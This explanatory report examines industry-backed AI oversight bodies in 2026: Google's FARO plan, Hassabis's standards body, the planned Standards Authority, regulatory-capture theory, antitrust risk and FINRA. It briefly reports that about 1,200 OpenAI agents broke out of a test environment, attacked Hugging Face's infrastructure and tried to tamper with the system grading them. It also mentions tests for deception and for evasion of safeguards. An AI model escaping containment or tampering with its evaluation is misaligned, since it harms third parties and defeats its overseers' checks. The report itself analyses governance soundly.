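# Industry Support for Independent AI Oversight Bodies and Whether They Can Earn Public Trust

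## What independence and public trust mean for an oversight body

An AI oversight body is an organisation that writes safety rules for the companies building artificial intelligence, tests their systems, or checks whether they keep their promises. Most of the debate about such bodies concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the few companies that build it. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Whether the public should trust such a body is a separate question from whether it would, and the answer depends mostly on the body's funding, appointments and legal powers.

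### The problem of checking

Someone outside a frontier AI company has little means of finding out whether its safety claims are true. The evidence sits in training records, internal test results and security arrangements that the company keeps confidential, often for good reason, and it takes an expert to read. Most outside assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out. When a company does open its files, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what comes out. (Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in the remedy they propose, which is more auditing with deeper access.)

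Government is the obvious candidate to close the gap, but it also has trouble with expertise and independence. Mark Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that much of the necessary knowledge is proprietary or held by company staff, that government pay and hiring rules make these people hard to recruit, and that rules written for one generation of models need rewriting for the next. Officials who know they lack expertise look for it elsewhere, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that they get it from the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests at stake. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) add in *Who Can Say No?* that governments also depend on these companies for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes.

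Party politics can also threaten an oversight body's independence. Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. Groups other than AI companies might also use a central regulator for their own purposes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, health care, universities and the media among the groups whose incomes AI threatens.

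*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) makes the fair complaint that people who want government control tend to list the failings of companies and then compare them with a government that has none, when they should compare real bodies. But the paper also expects market pressure to keep companies reducing risks voluntarily. It says this works best where users can see the improvement, and users can't see a rare, catastrophic fault until it happens.

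### Four types of body

Almost every overseer, in AI or elsewhere, is a version of one of these:

- A voluntary industry body, which firms set up, pay for and can leave. The Frontier Model Forum, where most leading AI companies coordinate on managing risk, is one.
- A supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The industry runs and pays for it, and it writes and enforces rules for its members, but a government agency can approve, change or overturn those rules and penalties. American brokerage firms must belong to one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), under the eye of the Securities and Exchange Commission.
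- A government body, which gets its powers from a statute. The US Food and Drug Administration, which makes drug companies prove that new medicines are safe and effective, is a familiar case.
- A private assessor, commercial or nonprofit, which examines a company and reports. An accounting firm that audits a company's books does this every year.

Oversight can also combine public and private roles. For instance, governments could license private supervisors and require AI companies to hire one. A body's legal form is an imperfect guide to its independence. A regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than a formally separate agency, according to The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016).

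### Five questions about independence

Independence here means an oversight body's ability to reach, publish and act on a finding that its funder or the government of the day dislikes. One can assess it by looking up who pays the body, who appoints and dismisses its leaders, what access it can compel and penalties it can impose, what it must publish, and who can act if it fails.

Guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already divides independence into five headings: role clarity, accountability and transparency, financing, leadership, and staff. *Governance of regulators Driving Regulators Performance* (2017), from CEER, the association of Europe's energy regulators, reproduces them. These headings suit regulators that already have legal powers. A private AI body may have none, so compulsion and failure need separate questions.

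Funding can threaten an oversight body's independence. A firm that pays its own checker can stop paying when it dislikes the findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all the laboratories pay into an independently managed pooled fund, so that none of them directly pays the people inspecting it. Public funding carries a similar risk. When the OECD surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries, 88% received their budgets one year at a time, which gives whoever controls the budget a yearly chance to show displeasure.

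The same survey found that the executive branch chose the heads of most of these regulators; parliaments did so in 15% of cases. Over half of the regulators didn't restrict what jobs their professional staff could hold before or after working there, so an inspector could be hoping for a job at the firm under inspection. Industry bodies often try to address the appointments problem with public governors, who are board members with no material business ties to the firms the body oversees. This helps only if those firms can't choose or remove the public governors.

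It is hard to judge an oversight body's powers from a list of them. A bank supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders and, as its strongest measures, freeze a product or withdraw a licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss supervisor FINMA as a cautionary example. It had broad powers, used many of them, and had voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest power, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Judging any power therefore means asking when the body last used it, and against whom.

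It is reasonable to keep some findings secret, since a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help people who want to misuse it. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and sending the complete report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. Independence then depends on who writes the summary.

If a private oversight body doesn't do its job, a public authority known as a backstop regulator can step in. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a White House accord in which the companies promised, among other things, to use external auditors. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and names neither the auditors nor any supervising agency, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. News broke the next day that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, as Ruberry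 (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The FTC is a partial backstop because its authority doesn't depend on the companies' consent, but a consumer-protection inquiry is narrow and might not catch a lazy auditor. We also can't keep adding overseers of overseers forever. A lecture published by the University of Cambridge concedes that there is no complete answer to who will guard the guardians, and that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete.

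### Trust and trustworthiness

Public trust is people's willingness to rely on a body's judgement, while trustworthiness is whether the body deserves that trust. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people in public debate talk a lot about trust and very little about trustworthiness, though only trustworthiness offers practical guidance. Increasing trust is a poor goal in itself, because people also trust successful fraudsters. As O'Neill puts it in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim."

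People can trust something that doesn't deserve it or distrust something that does, and O'Neill gives an example of each. Investors, many of them professionals, handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Some parents wrongly thought the MMR vaccine was more dangerous than measles, so they refused it and exposed their children to the disease. With an AI oversight body, a hospital would make the first mistake if it installed a model because of a worthless certificate. The public would make the second if it ignored a sound warning or refused a useful system that a competent body had properly checked.

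We can't distinguish these situations with polls. Polls record attitudes to whole classes of people, such as doctors or journalists, whereas a sensible person judges a particular claim by a particular body. Trustworthiness is much harder to measure than attitudes. O'Neill thinks this difficulty is fundamental, because the untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness.

O'Neill observed that decades of audits, targets and reporting rules had coincided with falling trust in the people subject to them. This correlation doesn't show that these measures caused the decline, and she grants that some of it reflected real malpractice. But she also saw how accountability systems could reduce trust, since much of the evidence they produce is useless to non-experts. A hospital consent form that no patient can follow, for example, may protect the doctor from liability while making the doctor look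 evasive. An overseer therefore has to give companies a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use, and it can do the first competently while failing at the second.

### Why a company would want an overseer

Companies do not usually ask for inspectors. When they do, at least four motives could explain it.

In a collective action problem, each firm does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Suppose two AI laboratories must each decide whether to spend extra months on safety testing. The invented scores below account for both profit and the risk of disaster, and higher scores are better for the laboratory.

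| | B tests longer | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests longer | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A releases early | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B tests longer, A does better by releasing early (4 points rather than 3). If B releases early, A still does better by releasing early (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both release early and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 3 by testing longer. Promising to test longer doesn't help, because breaking the promise always gains one point. A penalty for releasing early helps if the expected loss is more than that one point. If the overseer catches only half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 2 points, so an overseer that catches fewer violations because its access is weak needs larger penalties.

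Thomas sees this dilemma in Anthropic's recent decision to drop a safety commitment on new models, citing competitors who were "blazing ahead", and in OpenAI's decision to spend less time on testing before release. This reading could be right, but it assumes that both laboratories really prefer the top-left box of the table to the bottom-right one. A company that just wanted to release early could use the same dilemma as an excuse. The table also omits laboratories outside the scheme, which could release early and take the customers, so a company that really wants to escape the dilemma should want membership to be compulsory.

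Another motive is the industry's shared reputation. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled banks that failed. Each bank had reason to care about the others' finances because frightened depositors do not always distinguish between banks. AI companies may have a similar motive. After OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three comparable incidents, and later a fourth.

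Firms may also hope to prevent stricter laws. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would shield the railroads from hostile legislation. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the commission served the railroads. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. The letter is still very clear evidence of motive.

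The last motive, burdening rivals, has the largest literature. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. On this account, firms most want the state to control the entry of competitors. They tend to get this because a small group with a lot at stake will organise, while the costs to everyone else are spread too thinly for anyone to find it worth fighting back.

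Stigler's best illustration is trucking. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where railroads specialised in long hauls that trucks couldn't match. They were also looser where the roads were better, which a regulator acting only in the public interest would have chosen too.

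Economists later called the general idea capture, meaning that an overseer serves the firms it oversees and not the public. Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An anniversary essay in ProMarket praises the article but says that its most famous line overclaims. The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which even rules that do some good can burden small firms more heavily. For example, the American banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer but also drove many smaller ones out of business.

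AI companies already face this suspicion. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made much the same complaint. Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of compliance adds little to the barrier. That seems right for a company trying to build frontier models, but much less so for smaller developers if the rules also cover them.

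### Telling the motives apart

Almost any rule benefits someone, so a company's gain from a rule does not show why the rule exists. Carpenter and Moss require three things to establish capture: an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and intentional action by the industry that plausibly caused part of the shift. This test can't be applied to a body that does not yet exist, but the design its sponsors ask for can offer evidence of their motives, since the four motives call for different designs.

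| Motive | What a company would ask for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Collective action | Penalties that bind itself and every close competitor | It resists enforceable rules when a legislature offers them |
| Shared reputation | Inspection of members, and expulsion of the worst | It lets careless members stay |
| Forestalling law | A mild scheme, timed to a threatening bill | It supports a statute and a backstop regulator |
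| Burdening rivals | Fixed costs and thresholds that catch smaller firms | It accepts exemptions for smaller firms |

Another test is whether the promised rules require the company to do anything new. *Beyond Training* (2026) rated methods of controlling deployed AI models by whether individual companies could deliver them through self-regulation. Twelve suited self-regulation well, including output filters and limits on how fast a customer can send requests, because the major companies already used them. Three did not, and each needed a trusted outside party to verify it. The ratings leave out industry consortia, which might supply such a party. Still, a pledge to continue existing practice is weak evidence that a company wants to escape a race.

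According to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised President Trump against an industry standards body. Opposition from a company as large as Meta is some evidence against the idea that such a body would hurt only small firms, but a large company may also fear rules written by its competitors.

A company can have all four motives at once, and a selfish motive does not necessarily ruin the result. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence reduces the good a regulator does but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the arrangement. They suspect that weak capture is common. Stigler was far more pessimistic and thought it was useless to lecture commissioners about their duty. He argued that a commission would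 change only if its political support changed and its members were no longer rewarded for serving the industry.

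## The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The standards body that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 began as a proposal for a supervised self-regulatory organization. In June, Google wanted a private regulator whose rules a federal agency could veto. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body with no government overseer. In early December, it still had no announced leader, powers or opening date.

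### How the plan lost its government overseer

Google's June policy paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO. The industry would fund this body, which would write and enforce rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. Google left the choice of agency open, suggesting the Commerce, Treasury or Energy departments. It favoured a private body largely for staffing reasons. A FARO could pay market salaries, and its employees could hold security clearances and read classified material about threats. As precedents, Google listed FINRA, the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American power grid, state bar associations and the American Medical Association. The last is a strange choice, because American doctors don't have to join the Association and state boards license them.

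Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic asked that same month for rules closer to aviation regulation, with power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA. He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google's paper dealt mostly with documents and audits, but Hassabis wanted the body to test the models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, signs of deception, and attempts by AI agents to get round their safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with national security tests. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories "if deemed necessary", though Hassabis doesn't say who would decide.

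Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, based on the same template. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) describe the proposal as a FINRA-inspired body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan then stalled.

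Accounts of the reason differ. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since officials may have held back because the two men objected. Both also come from one report by the news site The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. 李 adds that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. If so, the companies had asked for an overseer and the government declined to provide one.

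The three companies also had a recent reason to act. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, most of them running an unreleased model, broke out of their test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI software, and the agents tried to tamper with the system grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry should slow down because of this incident and because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported the next day that the three companies' talks had started before the essay came out.

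OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

### The Authority in December 2026

The Authority does not appear to have launched by early December. None of the three companies seems to have announced a chief executive, members or powers for it, so what follows describes a plan.

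The working group had discussed several well-known candidates, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李 says nobody had yet contacted some of the candidates.

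The candidates discussed for scientific adviser raise clearer questions about the Authority's independence. One was Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Since the Authority is supposed to certify auditors, it might have to rule on METR's work. Another was Paul Christiano, who advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject far better than most possible candidates. But as is common in small fields, almost everyone qualified to advise the Authority already has a tie to someone it would oversee.

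According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how laboratories should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not settled whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group had not worked out how the two bodies would divide the work.

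By the end of November the companies' leaders were publicly asking for other measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law with compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and with outside evaluators working inside the companies. He also wanted the government to have the power to pause development, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. On the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Democrats had just won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which made a safety law more likely.

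This is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wants a private body to prevent legislation. It is weaker evidence about Google's motives, and companies can easily support an outline before Congress has specified the penalties.

### What changed from one design to the next

| | FARO (Google, June) | Standards body (Hassabis, July) | Standards Authority (reported in September) |
|---|---|---|---|
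| Government overseer | A federal agency with a veto | Federal oversight, agency unnamed | None |
| Members | Every developer of a frontier model | Every developer whose model reaches set benchmark scores | Undecided |
| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Not announced |
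| Before release | Developer attests that it followed its own safety framework | Body reviews the model up to 30 days ahead | Support for outside testing; in-house testing undecided |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Binding rules for members | Voluntary at first, later a condition of US deployment | No legal power to compel |
| Enforcement | Penalties unspecified | Exclusion from the US market, once mandatory | Not set out |

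Membership depends on what counts as a frontier model. Google would begin with models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, a threshold that other regulations already use. It concedes that this measure includes some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, so it would later switch to a test of what a model can do, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Either the FARO or the government's standards institute would write that test. Hassabis would have the standards body alone write it and regularly update the benchmarks. That makes technical sense, but it would also let a body funded mostly by its members decide which of their competitors must join.

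Neither Google nor Hassabis promises that independent directors would outnumber industry directors. FINRA requires a majority of public governors, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Google also wants the board to weigh safety against "bold innovation and speed to market". Company managers already look after speed to market, and it is hard to see why the safety regulator's board should too.

Nguyen and colleagues call the 30-day review part of "Google's proposal", but it comes from Hassabis's essay, and Google's June paper doesn't include it. Hassabis proposes that laboratories share models "up to 30 days before release", so 30 days is a maximum, and a laboratory that shared a model three days before release would apparently comply. However, a full 30 days would be a serious delay in this industry. David Robinson, who until recently was a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles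 Times that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to*, 2026).

The body Hassabis proposes would at first write its tests in consultation with the laboratories whose models it would test. This risks overfitting, where a developer tunes a model to do well on known questions without making it safer in general. He therefore wants the body eventually to build tests that the laboratories haven't seen.

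The biggest gap in Hassabis's plan is the move from voluntary to mandatory review. He says it could follow quickly once the review has proved "effective and robust". But a private body can't bar a company from the American market, so Congress or an agency would have to act, and the stalled executive order suggests how easily that can fail. Nguyen and colleagues also observe that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, so a reluctant company could nearly always argue, with some justification, that the tests aren't robust yet.

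Dropping the government overseer widens this gap. In the June design, a federal agency could have overruled a FARO that wrote weak rules, but nobody can overrule the Authority if it does the same. A company that dislikes strong rules can also leave, unless the founders bind themselves by contract or a law prevents it. The founders haven't published their terms, so they may still agree to such a contract.

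### What the public would see of an audit

Of the three designs, only Google's includes detailed terms for audits. Each frontier developer would publish a safety framework setting out the dangers it tests for and what it does about them. Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed it. Google calls this a procedural audit. It doesn't assess whether the framework is adequate, so a company that promised little could pass every year. Audits against common standards would begin once those standards exist.

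Google attaches three conditions. Auditors should receive "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", such as model cards, the summaries that developers issue with new models. The company should be able to respond to findings and propose a plan for fixing them before the auditor finalises the report. All final reports should go to the FARO in confidence.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, then skips the test once to meet a launch date. It still attests to the FARO before the launch that it has followed its framework. Some months later, the auditor reads the agreed documents. If the omission doesn't show up in them, the auditor misses it, because the auditor is limited to those documents and can't ask for the internal test logs. If it does show up, the company offers a plan to improve its procedures,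 the auditor finishes the report, and the FARO files it. In either case, the public would have the framework and the model card, which most frontier companies already publish, but wouldn't learn that the company had broken its promise.

There are decent reasons for each condition. Standard document sets make companies easier to compare and reduce the chance of leaks. Security researchers commonly let a firm repair a flaw before they describe it in public. But Google's terms treat a broken promise the same as an unrepaired flaw, and publishing that a company skipped a test it had promised to run gives an attacker very little help. Google's scheme could include two further measures without much trouble. One is Brundage and colleagues' suggestion of a public summary alongside a confidential full report, and the other is a rule that the final report must record what the auditor first found as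 well as how the company fixed it. Google's paper leaves room for both but offers neither.

### Objections from rivals, politicians and former insiders

Cohere's Aidan Gomez accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Cohere's later conduct is consistent with his acceptance of guardrails. In November it joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing a declaration in Paris that commits companies to some independent testing and to shutting down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

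Hassabis's design partly addresses this. Startups and universities whose models fall below the frontier would be exempt, any developer could qualify as a frontier laboratory, and the open-source community would have seats on the board. This protects small companies while they stay small. A company that catches up would face a test its established rivals had helped to write, just as it began to threaten them. The Authority may be worse in this respect. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments but could come under the standards later. They would then be subject to rules they had no part in making.

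A related worry is that a slowdown favours whichever company is ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when Amodei called for restraint. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and he thinks the present free-for-all is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but he objects to leaving the remedy to the industry.

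Senator Bernie Sanders wants "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". The usual reply is that legislation is slow and a voluntary body can start now. Hassabis's plan includes a route to binding rules, but nobody has described one for the Authority. International rules would take even longer than legislation, though there is some demand for them. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reported that by December Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A private body couldn't satisfy people who want a ban, however well it was run. For people who would accept binding safety standards, a voluntary body is useful only if it doesn't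 become an excuse to delay legislation.

Bill Gates also said in September that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, and at a conference in Amsterdam Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the idea of AI laboratories policing themselves. Robinson similarly called the White House accord "no substitute for hard law". These remarks are short, and they carry weight mainly because some of the speakers have worked inside large technology companies. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which the same three companies founded with Microsoft, raised a more specific doubt. In 李's summary, this person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution, which may not solve the problem. The companies should be able to explain what the Authority would do that the Forum couldn't. Certifying auditors and perhaps testing models would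 be real additions, if they happen.

Other critics think even this goes too far. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He told critics on X that models would wait in line for approval while China carried on without the same limits, Fortune (2026) reported. An industry body with well-paid staff and a 30-day maximum partly addresses the fear of queues but not the point about China, which is why the last step of Amodei's plan is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Zuckerberg's Meta, by contrast, wants each company to be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no central body, public or private, according to ETV Bharat. That would leave outsiders no better able to check the products' safety than they are now.

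### Five questions from the Council on Foreign Relations

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy are more sympathetic critics. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 23 July, they accepted that a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, but thought its success would depend on five questions the proposals had left open.

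The first concern is independence, because companies would pay for their own evaluation, as bond issuers did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A majority of public governors helps, but there is still concern about "composition drift", in which these governors acquire new interests over time and stop looking after the public's.

The second is national security. A body with early access to every laboratory's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would themselves be dangerous, unlike those from FINRA's inspections of stockbrokers. Too much involvement by the intelligence agencies would put the body under their control, but with too little, the United States may learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary. Google offered a partial answer with security-cleared staff and federal supervision. The Authority,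 as reported, has no government supervisor to arrange either.

The third concern is legitimacy. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by American companies. They also expect the public to distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Google hopes for treaties under which other countries would automatically accept a FARO's verdict, so allied governments' reluctance would also be a practical problem for its plan.

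Their fourth question is about access and talent. Companies can still refuse testers access to any new release, and they increasingly employ the people able to do the testing. The last question is about measurement. Benchmarks stop being informative once every model scores near the top, test results rarely include a margin of error, and a certificate issued in March may not describe the system in June if the developer has changed it.

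Nguyen and colleagues' main remedy is to split the work into three parts and fund each differently. Whoever defines "safe" and "tested" should receive no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would do the evaluations, perhaps by pairing a defence research organisation such as RAND with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Companies would commit money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

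This split largely answers Hassabis's argument for industry funding. He wants the industry's money because talent and large-scale computing are expensive, and most of that expense is in testing. Writing a standard should cost far less, so public or charitable funds could plausibly cover it. However, the proposal for this split doesn't name a source, and a government that pays for the standards gains influence over them. Evaluators can also measure only what their tools allow. If companies build those tools, a standard that requires a measurement no existing tool can make will have no effect, whoever wrote it. An independent board that decides which tools to build next would help. Despite these weaknesses, the split is better than anything in Google's or Hassabis's proposals, neither of which separates the money for writing the rules from the money for applying them.

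### Why an agreement on safety might be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreeing to limit output is a standard example, because scarcity raises prices. A pact among AI laboratories to slow down looks similar. Subscribers would keep paying for older models because the sellers had agreed not to outdo one another. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that such pacts can count as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation.

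Good intentions are a weak defence for restraining competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court replied, in effect, that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a trade group couldn't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI laboratories would be making a fairly similar argument if they justified a joint slowdown by the dangers of racing.

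Joint work on safety standards is easier to defend. Competitors in many industries write technical standards together, and courts usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. If three laboratories agree on how to test for bioweapons knowledge, each can still decide what to release and when. The legal risk is higher if they agree not to release any model that fails, and higher still if they agree on how fast anyone may improve their models. Hassabis's proposal covers all of these, from common tests to a coordinated slowdown.

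Amodei's September plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. On the second, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The lawyer Evan Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes this as a request for a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

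Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Miller also thinks the companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection. Whether Altman or Amodei is right depends on what the companies want to do. A company can slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July incident, and Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks. Common test methods probably don't need a waiver either. But a laboratory that would slow down only if its rivals did the same needs a promise from them, with some penalty for breaking it, and the Sherman Act may forbid such an agreement.

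Within a week, on 18 September, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's about not waiting. Several executives praising the same essay isn't in itself an agreement, and American courts generally want evidence of more than parallel behaviour. Still, the suit shows that even talking about a slowdown in public can bring legal costs, and that companies that ask for permission can appear to be admitting they need it.

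Existing law gives the companies only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers some joint research and standards work. For ventures that notify the government, it provides a case-by-case assessment and limits the damages they might owe, but this is well short of immunity. The Act is also an awkward fit for an agreement to do less research, because it was meant to encourage companies to do research together. Holland & Knight therefore think the companies should involve the government and may need a new exemption from Congress.

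Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have asked whether the proposed antitrust waiver would strengthen the biggest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. "Ruse" seems too strong, because the lawsuit shows that the legal risk is real. Their suspicion of a broad exemption is more reasonable, because competitors allowed to discuss product timing could easily stray into discussing customers and prices.

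The loss of the government overseer also affects the Authority's antitrust risk. In 1963 the Supreme Court let two Texas securities dealers sue the New York Stock Exchange after it made its members cut off the dealers' private telephone lines without explanation. The Exchange regulated itself under the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Commission had no power to review that particular decision, so antitrust law applied. In 1975 the Court protected the Exchange's fixed commission rates, which the Commission did supervise, from antitrust law. A FARO with an active federal supervisor could have tried to claim similar protection, especially if Congress had written it into a statute. The Authority would have no such supervisor. It would be safest from lawsuits if it only published advice, and most exposed if it punished a member or delayed a competitor's model.

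## FINRA, the financial self-regulator that the AI proposals copy

FINRA, which Google and Hassabis both took as their model for an AI regulator, is a private nonprofit corporation with more than 3,200 member firms. A brokerage that it expels can no longer legally do business. FINRA regularly punishes individual brokers and small firms, but there is much less evidence that it restrains large ones. This is a problem for proposals to copy it in the AI industry, which is dominated by large companies.

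### How membership became compulsory

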